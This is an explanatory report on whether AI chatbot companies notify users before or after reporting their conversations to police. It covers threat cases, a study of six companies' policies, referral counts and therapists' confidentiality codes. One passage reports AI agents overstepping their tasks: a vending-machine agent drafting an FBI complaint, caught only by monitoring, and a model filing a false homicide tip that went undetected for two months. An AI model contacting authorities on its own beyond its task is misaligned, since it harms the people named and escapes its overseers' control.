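# Informing Users Before an AI System Reports Them to the Authorities

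## What a report is, and the four moments at which a user can be told

Companies that run AI chatbots, called providers here, keep the conversations on their own servers, where software can scan them for signs of danger and staff can read them. By 2026 some providers were passing private conversations to the police unprompted. Such a handover is called a report, or a referral when a company makes it. In the best-documented cases, the user seems to have first learned of the report when officers visited. There is no settled answer to whether someone should tell the user sooner, or when and in what words. Therapists have faced a version of this problem for half a century, but AI companies have hardly addressed it in public.

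*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of reporting by three features: the company acts without a request, the material comes from a private exchange between a user and an AI, and the recipient is a state authority. A tip from another user falls outside the definition because someone else started the process. So does a message to a parent, a contact the user has named or a crisis line. Those messages mostly lead to care, whereas a report can end in prosecution.

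### Three cases, and the time between message and report

On Friday 14 August 2026, a man in San Francisco told Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes these words from a police report obtained by the San Francisco Standard, a local news site. Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man told the Standard that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. The American Prospect, a political magazine, noted from the Standard's reporting that Anthropic, citing internal policy, refused to show the police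 the actual messages, so the officers had only the company's account of them.

Six weeks later, at 5.10 on the morning of Saturday 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. At about 1.07 the next morning she wrote that she had a new gun and that this was the "last chance", according to the arrest report described in Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*. Investigators wrote in that report that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, that a human review team read them because they were so severe, and that the team then contacted law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a felony charge dated 30 September, under a Florida statute on written threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism,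 and an arraignment due on 2 November. The sheriff said that she used AI like a "diary". She reportedly denied any real intention to attack, according to RMF24's Polish news item *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) cautions that this account comes from investigators and that Anthropic had not confirmed how it handled her conversation.

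In the third case, the company made no report. According to Mother Jones, in June 2025 the automated review system at OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, flagged a user who had described scenarios of gun violence at length. Some staff debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the case fell short of their threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and OpenAI only banned the account. On 10 February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones reports that the attacker killed two relatives at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. Cheon and colleagues give the number killed as eight; a death toll of nine includes the attacker. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour, and nobody can say whether a report from OpenAI would have changed the outcome.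 British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police.

The intervals matter because a user can be warned of a coming report only if some time passes between the decision to report and the telephone call. In San Francisco, almost four days went by. What Anthropic did in that time is not public, and because a weekend fell in the middle, a reviewer may have read the message on the Friday or only on the Monday. Either way, someone probably had time to write to the man. Doing so may still have been unwise, since he had claimed to own a rifle and had named his target.

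In the Florida case, the published dates show only that Anthropic contacted law enforcement after 5.10 on the Saturday and before the charge on the Wednesday. It could have done so a few hours after the message about the gun, or almost five days after it.

In a more recent case, on 24 November 2026, a South Korean man in his forties who was angry at Claude's answers wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and ship explosives there as cargo. Police sources say that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). The FBI passed the matter to South Korea's National Police Agency, and investigators traced an IP address to a flat in Namyangju, outside Seoul. Officers searched the flat on 2 December, with a special forces unit standing by, and found no explosives. The man said that he had been swearing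 at the AI as a joke. The police judged that he posed no danger and closed the operation on the spot, though they were still considering whether they could charge him. In this case, almost all of the eight days between the message and the search came after the report.

A report can end in a conviction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes another Florida user, whom OpenAI reported to the FBI after he wrote to ChatGPT in March about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill and received eight years' probation.

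### How a conversation reaches the state

The San Francisco, Florida and South Korean reports all began inside the company. Cheon and colleagues divide this route into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. An automated system flags a conversation, and an employee reads the flagged text and decides, by internal criteria, whether to refer it. If it is referred, the company sends law enforcement all or part of the conversation, perhaps with account details, and prosecutors and courts may later use what it sent. The user typed the text to get a reply, and each step takes it further from that purpose. By the end, the aim has shifted from preventing harm to punishing.

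United States law permits but does not require such disclosures in some circumstances. The Stored Communications Act, the federal statute on messages that service providers hold, lets a provider voluntarily disclose the contents of messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act applies directly to chatbot companies and use it only as a benchmark. Because the disclosure is voluntary, a person at the company decides whether to make it, and that person could write to the user just before calling the police.

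Child sexual abuse material falls under a stricter rule. An online service that gains actual knowledge of apparent material of this kind must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes reports to law enforcement. The duty applies whether or not anyone is in imminent danger. The company has almost no discretion, so hearing from the user could change very little, except perhaps where a reviewer has misread an image.

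Police can also ask a company for a user's data, with a warrant or, when time is short, an emergency request. In a November 2026 case that involved email rather than a chatbot, someone sent death threats and a school bomb threat to the official address of the Miami-Dade County sheriff in Florida. Detectives sent Google an emergency disclosure request and used the subscriber records and connection logs to find a suspect. The first email arrived at 3.21 p.m., and state agents were at the suspect's hotel by 10 that night, according to the CBS News article *Central Florida man accused of emailing threats to Miami-Dade Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz*. A company's answer to such a request is not a report in the sense used here, because the suspicion started with the police.

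A user may be more likely to hear about a government request for their data than about a company's decision to report them to the authorities. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* notes that Anthropic generally notifies users when a government asks for their data, with exceptions that include emergencies. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies and found none that disclosed whether a user would be told of a referral afterwards.

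Outsiders cannot always tell which route a conversation took to the authorities. In August 2026, police in San Antonio, Texas, arrested a 22-year-old man over queries in an Anthropic chat about shooting at a nearby elementary school. Tom's Hardware reports that the FBI had alerted the police. It is unclear how the FBI obtained the chat, and the man may not have known either.

The remaining route needs no employee. An AI agent, a system that can act as well as answer, may have access to email, a telephone line or web forms, and could use any of these to contact the police on its own. According to O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models*, this behaviour had occurred in research settings, with no known instance in ordinary use. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes one such experiment, in which a Claude-based agent called Claudius ran the vending machines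 in Anthropic's offices. After ten days without a sale, Claudius closed the business, then found that it was still being charged a $2 fee. It drafted an email to the FBI's cybercrime division about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". According to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*, the email never reached the FBI because the team monitored all outgoing messages.

No such check caught a false tip that another Anthropic model submitted on 18 July 2026. During an automated test on randomly selected websites, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. The police system treated the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and informed the police on 7 October. So the people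 running a system can take more than two months to learn that it has contacted the police.

As far as the published accounts show, neither incident involved an accusation against a user. But they change the problem of notice, because an agent already talking with a user could mention the report in its next message, more easily than a review team could notify them. Unless someone checks the agent's outgoing messages, though, no person will consider the user's reply.

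### Where each kind of notice falls

A provider can notify users about reporting at four points. A standing notice is a general statement, made before any conversation, of what the provider may report and how it decides. An in-conversation warning reminds a user who is nearing a subject that could lead to a report that the provider may report what follows. Prior notice means telling a particular user that a report about them is about to go out. Later notice means telling them after it has gone, usually once the danger has passed. A provider that gives prior notice can also offer an opportunity to respond, which is a separate step that lets the user explain or correct the facts before the decision is final.

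The Florida case has enough published dates to show where each would have fallen.

| Date | Event | Notice possible at that point |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 September 2026 | Anthropic's privacy policy, in the version then current, takes effect | Standing notice |
| 26 September, 5.10 a.m. | The woman writes that she will attack the sheriff's office | In-conversation warning |
| 27 September, about 1.07 a.m. | She writes that she has a new gun | In-conversation warning, if none came earlier |
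| Between 26 and 30 September, hour unpublished | The review team reads the messages and decides to report | Prior notice, with or without an opportunity to respond |
| By 30 September | Deputies detain her; a felony charge follows | None needed to reveal the report: the arrest does that |
| After the arrest | The case goes to court | Later notice, chiefly of what Anthropic handed over |

Anthropic's privacy policy did give her a standing notice of a kind. It had been in force for sixteen days when she wrote the first message, and it allowed the company to share personal data with law enforcement to prevent serious harm. Yet *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes her as apparently unaware that employees could read her chats. Publishing a notice does not ensure that users know what it says. If she had known, she could have kept her diary on paper, and giving users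 that choice is the main benefit of a standing notice. After the arrest, the sheriff gave a blunt standing notice of his own: "Users need to understand that you are never truly anonymous."

An in-conversation warning arrives when the user is more likely to take it in. In the Florida case, the user's first reported message was already the threat, so warning her before it would have required some earlier sign. A warning straight after it would still have come about twenty hours before she mentioned the gun. According to Tom's Hardware, the messages, including the one about the gun, are likely to be the evidence supporting the charge. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's activity was extensive, which implies many opportunities for a warning, but nobody knows whether one would have deterred the attacker or just driven the planning elsewhere.

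A company can give prior notice only after a reviewer decides to report the user and before it calls the police. By then it is too late for the user to change what they said, and they may already have committed an offence. The Florida statute covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", and Tom's Hardware suggests that a chatbot conversation may qualify. If it does, the offence was complete before any reviewer had made a decision, and a message from Anthropic after that decision could not have undone it. The message could still have affected whether the company called the sheriff, if someone was willing to read the user's reply.

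That proviso separates prior notice from an opportunity to respond. A company that writes "we are about to contact the police" is open with the user but gives them no chance to reply, whereas asking what the user meant and waiting for an answer lets the reply affect the company's decision. The South Korean man's explanation was the same before and after the search, but he gave it to officers who had come to look for explosives. If Anthropic had asked him on 24 November, he might have said the same thing with far less trouble for himself and the police.

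A chance to respond is most useful when the suspected mistake concerns a fact, and much less useful when everything depends on what the user intended. One of these users said they were joking, another that they were keeping a diary, and a third that they were swearing at a machine. All three explanations may be true, but a reviewer can't confirm any of them, because a person who did mean it would have every reason to write the same. Other replies are easier to check. Someone else may have been using the account, or the alarming passage may come from a novel in progress, in which case the user can supply the manuscript.

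Later notice cannot prevent a wrongful report, but it can reach people who would otherwise never learn of one. If the police look into a report and drop it without a visit, the user may not find out that the police have a file on them. Notice can still help after an arrest, because the user may not know what was sent. In the South Korean case, it is not clear from press reports which user details the FBI received, or whether Anthropic sent earlier parts of the conversation, including Claude's own replies. A man trying to show that he was joking would want to know this. Later notice also has to wait until the police action is over, since a message to him on 25 November would have come after the report but still given him a week's warning of the search.

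The four also differ in whom they reach. A standing notice goes to everyone who uses the service, nearly all of whom will never write anything that a reviewer reads. An in-conversation warning goes to people who stray near the subject, including novelists and people in distress who want help. Prior notice and later notice can reach only people whom the provider has decided to report. Prior notice therefore comes too late to tell people that they might be reported before they confide in a chatbot. A standing notice, however well written, does not help a user whose joke a reviewer has already taken seriously.

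These definitions leave out account bans, which can also alert a user. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, and Anthropic banned the San Francisco man's. A user who finds an account closed soon after typing a threat can guess that somebody at the company has read it, and might guess that the police have too. The published accounts do not give the order in which Anthropic banned the man and called the police. If the ban came first, he had a form of unexplained prior notice.

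## What AI companies tell users about reports today

A closed account is an unclear sign that a user has been reported, and the obvious place to look for clearer information is the companies' published documents. Cheon and colleagues collected their 27 documents in October 2026: six each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, four from Google, three from Microsoft and two from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They include privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices, and rules and statistics on government requests.

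### How the study judged the policies

The study starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and anyone who passes it to a new recipient or uses it for a new purpose must justify doing so. Chatbot conversations have no settled norms yet, so Cheon and colleagues chose a baseline in which a company may use a conversation to produce replies but must justify doing anything else with it. They present this as a value judgment and don't claim that users expect it. Someone who wants AI companies to be more vigilant might find some of their criteria too strict, but could still use their findings about what the documents contain.

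They drew up eight criteria for a justified report, partly by analogy with three sets of American rules that let someone disclose confidential information to prevent harm: the health-privacy law HIPAA, the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for psychotherapists. A report that fails a "required" criterion is unjustified. A "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published beforehand. A "recommended" criterion adds protection, but a report can be justified without it. The table splits the criterion on notice into two parts.

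| Criterion | Strength | Finding for the six companies |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| A person decides, from facts in the conversation, using factors published beforehand | Required | Only OpenAI states that people decide; no company publishes the deciding facts |
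| Police hear only of risks to others, not of self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI has stated this |
| The company hands over only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft mentions a limit on the amount |
| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | Outside the companies' control, so not assessed |
| Notice beforehand of criteria and procedure | Required | Only OpenAI describes both |
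| Notice to the user after a report | Recommended | No company promises it |

Three of the four authors evaluated the documents independently. They left out the state's criterion and counted notice twice, so they made eight judgments for each company, or 48 in all. In the first round, all three agreed on 40 (83%). They then settled a rule about which documents take priority and judged the seven affected items again, after which they all agreed on 41 (85%). Every disagreement was two against one, and the majority view stood.

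Those percentages show only that the three evaluators applied the same guidelines in much the same way, as the paper acknowledges. The evaluators agreed about every company on notice after a report. That finding is also easy to check, because a single sentence in any of the documents would refute it. Notice before a report was harder to grade, and the evaluators disagreed about Anthropic and Google.

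### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI owes its good marks mostly to one page, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted on 28 April, eleven weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The page describes a process in which software first scans what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known material.

When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case up for closer review. If the breach merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

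A smaller group of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm gets a deeper investigation. Staff assess the overall risk using unpublished "structured criteria", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. It may do so even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date. According to Cheon and colleagues, OpenAI had already described this looser test to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence in a letter of 26 February, two months before it posted the notice.

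On the page, OpenAI never mentions telling the user about a referral. It writes that most enforcement happens directly between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line", and that it contacts others in "sensitive cases". Users can appeal "enforcement decisions", but nothing suggests that a referral counts as one. So a user could presumably win an appeal, get the account back and never learn that the police had received the conversation. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether it would tell the police that it had reversed the ban.

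OpenAI aims to ban a user as soon as it finds a serious breach, but it investigates further before it calls the police. If staff follow that order, a closed account will give some users a hint before the police know anything, so not telling them about the referral protects less than it seems to.

OpenAI is more open when it plans to contact somebody other than the police. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, a feature that lets an adult name someone for the company to alert about a serious risk of self-harm. Cheon and colleagues reproduce the feature's wording. If monitoring software detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and any alert leaves out the transcript. So OpenAI already warns users in the conversation, before human review, even when time is short. Threats against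 others are a different case because the user did not choose the police as a contact and may have reasons to run from them, but technical difficulty is probably not what stops OpenAI from warning that user.

### What the other five companies disclose

The rest of the wording is less detailed. It comes from the companies' pages as they appeared between 9 and 12 October 2026, which Cheon and colleagues quote at length.

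The clause on serious harm in Anthropic's privacy policy covers harm to property as well as to people, and requires only a good-faith belief that sharing the data is reasonably necessary. In its consumer terms, the company goes further and reserves the right to report information about a user "at our sole discretion", including the user's prompts and Claude's answers. The company also mentions in the privacy policy that it has systems that flag harmful content, but it does not connect the flags to reports or state that a person reads a conversation before the company sends it to the police.

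Meta's terms do connect detection with the police. They describe dedicated teams and technical systems that look for harmful conduct, and list what Meta may do in response "based on our assessment", including notifying the user, offering help, disabling the account and contacting law enforcement. Meta does not promise to notify users when it contacts the police. It is also unclear who makes the assessment. If the phrase refers to the dedicated teams, then Meta, like OpenAI, states that people decide.

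Microsoft explains its reports most directly, in a published Q&A about what it gives governments "absent a formal legal request". It sometimes discloses limited information to prevent an emergency involving death or serious injury, and it may report crimes against itself, its staff or its customers. But the Q&A is company-wide, and the documents don't confirm that it applies to conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. If it doesn't, the only information Copilot users have about reports is the general purposes in the privacy statement.

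Google and xAI disclose the least. Google may share personal information "outside of Google" to protect the rights, property or safety of the company, its users or the public. xAI may disclose it to "others" for similar purposes, including protecting the personal safety of "any person". These clauses probably cover reports to the police, but users would have to infer this because neither company names the police as a recipient there.

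The gaps matter most to users who write about suicide. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". OpenAI did not repeat this statement in the April notice, but it has not withdrawn it either, so the study treats it as still in force. The other five companies' documents do not rule out sending such a conversation to the police. Anthropic has described how Claude should direct a suicidal user to helplines and other human support, without saying whether the police might also be told.

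These clauses seem to have changed little during the autumn. xAI replaced its privacy policy on 11 October but kept the same provisions on disclosure. Anthropic's new usage policy, scheduled for 12 November, mentions detection and monitoring but sets no conditions for reports to outsiders. OpenAI published more substantial news in two posts, described below.

### Narrow notices and broad clauses

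OpenAI updated its American privacy policy on 10 September 2026, more than four months after the April notice. It reserves the right to share personal data, including information about a user's interactions with its services, with government authorities to protect its own rights or property. It may also do so if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law. A person who reads only the notice would conclude that OpenAI reports imminent violence against others, but the policy allows far more. OpenAI does not explain which document governs a referral.

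Cheon and colleagues' results depend on whether a company's broad clauses or its specific passages about referrals take priority. The evaluators first used the broad clauses to determine what a company could report, and found that no company limited its reports to physical danger or to imminent risks. They then adopted a rule that a passage specifically about referrals outranks a general clause, which made OpenAI the only company to set both limits. The three evaluators agreed about OpenAI in both rounds, so the rule alone produced the difference, and their agreement can't show which reading is right.

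Microsoft's result depends on the same rule. Its Q&A refers to "limited information", while its privacy statement allows it to disclose the content of emails and stored files. Unless the Q&A takes precedence, none of the six companies limits how much it hands over.

The notice is probably the better guide to what OpenAI usually does, since it describes an actual procedure. OpenAI's staff also seem to have applied a narrow test in 2025, when they decided against reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker. But the privacy policy is the safer guide for a user deciding what to type, because it shows what the company may do, and it would allow OpenAI to start reporting thefts at any time.

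Companies presumably keep their reporting terms broad because nobody can list every danger in advance, a narrow test may miss a real attack, and they want to avoid liability. Cheon and colleagues accept these reasons but argue that the company should bear the burden of vagueness because it takes the conversation out of its original setting. They add that OpenAI and Meta already specify which conversations can trigger an alert to a trusted contact or a parent, and who reviews them. A company could remove the conflict by adding one sentence to its privacy policy saying that reports it makes on its own initiative follow the narrower notice.

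The finding about notice afterwards holds on either reading. However, the study covers only documents, and a company could notify reported users without having promised to. The published accounts of the San Francisco, Florida and South Korean cases give no sign that Anthropic did so. The study also leaves out Grok as it runs inside the social network X, includes no company from outside the United States, and found no law enforcement policy for xAI.

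### Over 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI published its first known count of referrals to law enforcement, "over 200" between July and September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company did not break the count down by place or outcome or give a figure for any earlier quarter, and outsiders cannot check the number. OpenAI promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and an update every six months.

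OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for other kinds of disclosure in the first half of 2026, which help readers interpret the figure.

| Kind of disclosure | Who starts it | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | OpenAI | July–September 2026 | Over 200 |
| Requests for account details, without conversations | Government | January–June 2026 | 620 |
| Requests for content, such as conversations | Government | January–June 2026 | 146 |
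| Emergency requests | Government | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | OpenAI, under a legal duty | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

The periods differ in length and don't overlap, so the comparison is rough. At the early 2026 rate, OpenAI received about 73 requests for content and 14 emergency requests every three months. Its own referrals would outnumber the requests for content by nearly three to one. The true ratio may be lower because requests were growing fast. The three kinds of request together rose from 309 in the second half of 2025 to 794 in the next six months.

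OpenAI also reports how often it disclosed user data in the second half of 2025. It did so in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, affecting 84 accounts, and one of ten emergency requests. (These totals exclude American national security requests, which OpenAI may publish only as a range, in this case 0 to 249.) If each referral in the third quarter of 2026 concerned a different person and included some of the conversation, then OpenAI volunteered content from more than twice as many users in those three months as it had disclosed content from under content requests in the earlier six. Neither assumption is certain, since OpenAI has not published what a typical referral contains.

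For any one user, a referral is still very unlikely. ChatGPT had reached around a tenth of the world's adults by July 2025, according to an estimate that Cheon and colleagues cite. The count cannot show how many of the 200 referrals were false positives. A tally of referrals that the police closed without action would help, although OpenAI may not always hear how a case ended.

The child-safety reports number about 700 a day. The study excluded them because the law requires them, so its findings about notice do not apply to them.

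In the same October post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The company planned to begin introducing this within weeks. Parents can expect more explanation than the user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and that OpenAI is working on a similar alert for pauses.

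When a chat is ended, the last message could warn the user that staff may read the exchange and that the police may hear of it. The coverage does not mention any such wording. Without it, a frightened user may assume that officers are on their way when no reviewer has looked at the chat, while another may mistake the ending for a fault and open a new chat.

OpenAI came closer to a real warning on 16 November, when it announced new measures in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, if a user tries to obtain or generate sexual material involving children, ChatGPT will show a warning that describes the harm and points to specialist services that help people change their behaviour. It will also remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours. OpenAI said that repeated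 violations could lead to longer restrictions, account closure and reports to law enforcement, but Kumari does not make clear whether users see these consequences on the screen.

If the user does see it, the word "repeated" could mislead. The legal duty to report apparent abuse material applies even to a first offence, so someone who uploads an illegal image may set off a report straight away. A user who has only typed a request may be in a different position, and would want to know which rule applies.

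### The notice that companies promise when a government asks

Five of the six companies do promise to tell users about one kind of disclosure to the police, the kind made in response to a government request. OpenAI's policy on such requests (2026) allows disclosure only under valid legal process or in emergencies involving death or serious physical injury. According to Cheon and colleagues, the companies' rules on telling the user differ mainly in their exceptions.

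| Company | Notice of a government request | Stated exceptions | Notice once the exception ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before disclosure | Legal prohibition | Yes |
| Microsoft | Before disclosure | Legal prohibition | Yes |
| Google | By email, before disclosure | Include emergencies | Yes, if Google learns that the emergency has passed |
| Meta | Before disclosure | Legal prohibition, child exploitation, emergencies, or when notice would be counterproductive | Yes |
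| Anthropic | Yes, timing not stated | Legal prohibition and rare cases, including a child at risk and emergencies | Not mentioned |
| xAI | No policy found | – | – |

When telling a user immediately would be dangerous, Google and Meta promise to tell them later. But this promise applies only when the authorities ask for the user's data. For example, if detectives request a user's messages during a bomb threat, Google promises to inform the user once it learns that the threat is over. It makes no such promise when it finds the messages itself and reports them to the detectives.

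The difference may exist because notice of a request gives the user time to hire a lawyer and contest it, whereas a referral involves no court order to contest. That would explain a promise of notice before disclosure, but not why Google and Meta also promise to notify users after an emergency, when the police already have the data. At that point notice only lets the user know what happened, which is at least as useful to someone the company reported on its own initiative. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies extend the practice to their own referrals.

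Under the present rules, a user could also learn of an investigation without learning that the company had started it. Police who receive a referral may come back with a warrant for the rest of the account, and the company would then notify the user of the warrant unless a court forbids it.

### What a user who read every page would know

In October 2026, a ChatGPT user who wanted full information about reports to the authorities had to read six documents, which total roughly 10,000 words in the versions the researchers saved. They cover some questions better than others.

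A user writing a novel about a school shooting can learn from the April notice that a reviewer should look at the surrounding conversation before anyone calls the police, but not which facts would convince the reviewer that the user was planning a real attack. A user who is thinking about suicide can find OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it does not "currently" send such cases to the police, but the word leaves open whether that practice will change. If a user wants to talk about an old theft, the notice indicates that OpenAI would report it to the police only if someone were in danger, while the privacy policy says OpenAI may pass it on. None of these users can find out what information OpenAI would send, or whether it would ever tell them.

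A Claude user had as many documents to read but would learn less from them. For the same situations, the user could conclude only that Anthropic may decide whether and what to report. Anthropic's pages do not establish that a person would read the conversation before any report.

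## How therapists tell clients about the limits of confidentiality and about a report

Therapists also hear things in private that they may have to report to the authorities, and their professional codes require them to explain this early on. They promise confidentiality with stated exceptions, known as the limits of confidentiality. In practice, a therapist states these limits at the first session, reminds the client when the conversation nears one of them, and tells the client before making a report, sometimes making the call with the client in the room. The equivalents for an AI provider are a standing notice, a warning during the conversation, and notice before a report.

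### One case, from the first session to the telephone call

The codes don't supply a script, but an American social worker might say something like this at her first session with a father who has come to her about his temper: "What you tell me stays private, with a few exceptions. If I have reason to think someone is hurting a child, I have to report it. If I think you are about to seriously hurt yourself or another person, I may have to involve other people, possibly the police. I'll tell you first if I can do that safely. What would you like to ask me about this?"

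A flat promise to tell him first would be easier to remember, but she might have to break it.

Two months later, he says he "lost it" with his nine-year-old son on Sunday, then stops. She might say, "Before you go on, I want to remind you of what we discussed at the start. If you tell me you hurt him, I'll have to report it. I'd still like to hear what happened, and I'll help you deal with whatever follows."

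This reminder lets him choose what to say, but if he changes the subject, perhaps nobody will learn what happened to the boy. She also should not let him think that silence will prevent a report. American laws on child abuse generally require a report on reasonable suspicion, and his half-finished sentence may already have raised that suspicion.

Suppose he goes on to say that he hit the boy with a belt and left bruises. She could then say, "I have to call child protective services this afternoon. I'll tell them what you told me about Sunday and the bruises. I won't tell them about your marriage, because they don't need that. They'll probably want to talk to you and your son, and I don't know what they'll decide. Have I got anything wrong? You can stay while I call, and speak to them yourself if you want."

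The therapist's question lets the client correct the details, but he can't release her from the duty to report. If he stays for the call, he hears exactly what she tells the agency and can add to it, and she can see how he reacts. Even if he does most of the talking, she would normally still have to make the report herself because the legal duty is hers.

If the father instead says that he has bought a gun and will wait outside his wife's new flat that evening, the third step becomes dangerous. If the social worker tells him she is about to call the police, he might leave at once and reach the flat before they do. She could reasonably say nothing about the call until officers have found him or his wife is safe, and then explain it to him.

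### What the professional codes require

The main American codes come from the American Psychological Association (APA), the National Association of Social Workers (NASW) and the American Counseling Association (ACA). In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors, including psychiatrists, but not most therapists.

The social workers' rules are in the NASW's *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, and the counsellors' are in the ACA's code of ethics (2014). For psychologists, the APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) is a draft revision, but it keeps the current code's position on the points discussed here. The APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* lists an August 2026 session on the latest draft. The doctors' rules are in the GMC's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*, part of its *Confidentiality* (2017).

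| Code | Duty to tell the client before a report | Words that allow silence |
|---|---|---|
| APA | No specific duty | None needed |
| NASW | Explain the disclosure and its potential consequences | "when feasible and to the extent possible" |
| ACA | Inform clients and involve them in the decision | Only as far as possible |
| GMC, disclosure in the public interest | Tell the patient of the intention to disclose | "unless it is not safe or practicable to do so" |
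| GMC, disclosure required by law | Tell the patient "whenever practicable" | "unless it would undermine the purpose of the disclosure" |

Psychologists have the weakest duty. They are required to discuss confidentiality and its limits at the outset "unless it is not feasible or is contraindicated", and again as circumstances change. "Contraindicated" is a medical term for something that would harm a particular patient, so a psychologist could calm a client in acute panic before explaining the exceptions to confidentiality. The qualification applies to this general discussion of confidentiality.

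The APA allows psychologists to disclose confidential information without consent where the law requires it, or where the law permits it for a purpose such as protecting someone from harm. It does not require them to tell the client first. An imminent report is arguably a change of circumstances, which would require the psychologist to discuss confidentiality again. Even then, the psychologist could probably comply by repeating the general limits without mentioning the report.

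The current code requires psychologists to tell a client before they send an unpaid bill to a collection agency, and to give the client a chance to pay promptly. A client who owes money therefore has a firmer right to a warning than one whom the psychologist is about to report to the police. This difference is sensible because a debtor can end the problem by paying, whereas a dangerous client who hears about a report may make the problem worse.

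Social workers have a firmer duty to inform clients, whether the client is in danger or poses the danger. The NASW says that legal obligations can override loyalty to a client and that "clients should be so advised". Its examples include a duty to report that the client has abused a child or threatened to harm someone.

The two qualifications in the NASW rule probably cover different problems. "When feasible" seems to be about whether the social worker can tell the client at all. She may not be able to if he has walked out and isn't answering his phone. "To the extent possible" seems to be about how much she can tell him. She might say that she is calling the police but not where his wife is staying.

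Neither phrase mentions danger. A social worker who doesn't tell a client about a report because he might attack someone has to argue that telling him wasn't feasible, or that preventing harm mattered more. She has to make that judgment herself, because the code does not rank the profession's values and standards when they conflict, as the NASW's *Highlighted Revisions to the Code of Ethics* (2021) explains.

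Counsellors should go further and involve the client in the decision to disclose, as far as possible. The ACA also lists "veracity", or dealing truthfully with people, among its principles, and it expects counsellors to explain informed consent in clear language and arrange an interpreter where necessary. These rules may change soon. *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), from NBCC, the board that certifies American counsellors, described a comprehensive revision under way in January.

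Doctors in Britain have the most detailed instructions. Before disclosing information in the public interest, a doctor should consider whether to ask for the patient's consent. If she has already decided to disclose, she should not ask, presumably because a refusal would change nothing and asking would mislead the patient. She should instead tell the patient what she intends to do and consider any reasons the patient gives for objecting, although she has largely made up her mind by then.

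The GMC does not say what would make telling the patient unsafe or impracticable, but its reasons for not seeking consent are a good guide. Asking might put the doctor or others at risk of serious harm, or undermine the purpose of the disclosure by prejudicing the investigation of a serious crime. There may also be no time to ask. The doctor "should" tell the patient, and "must" document either how she did so or why she did not.

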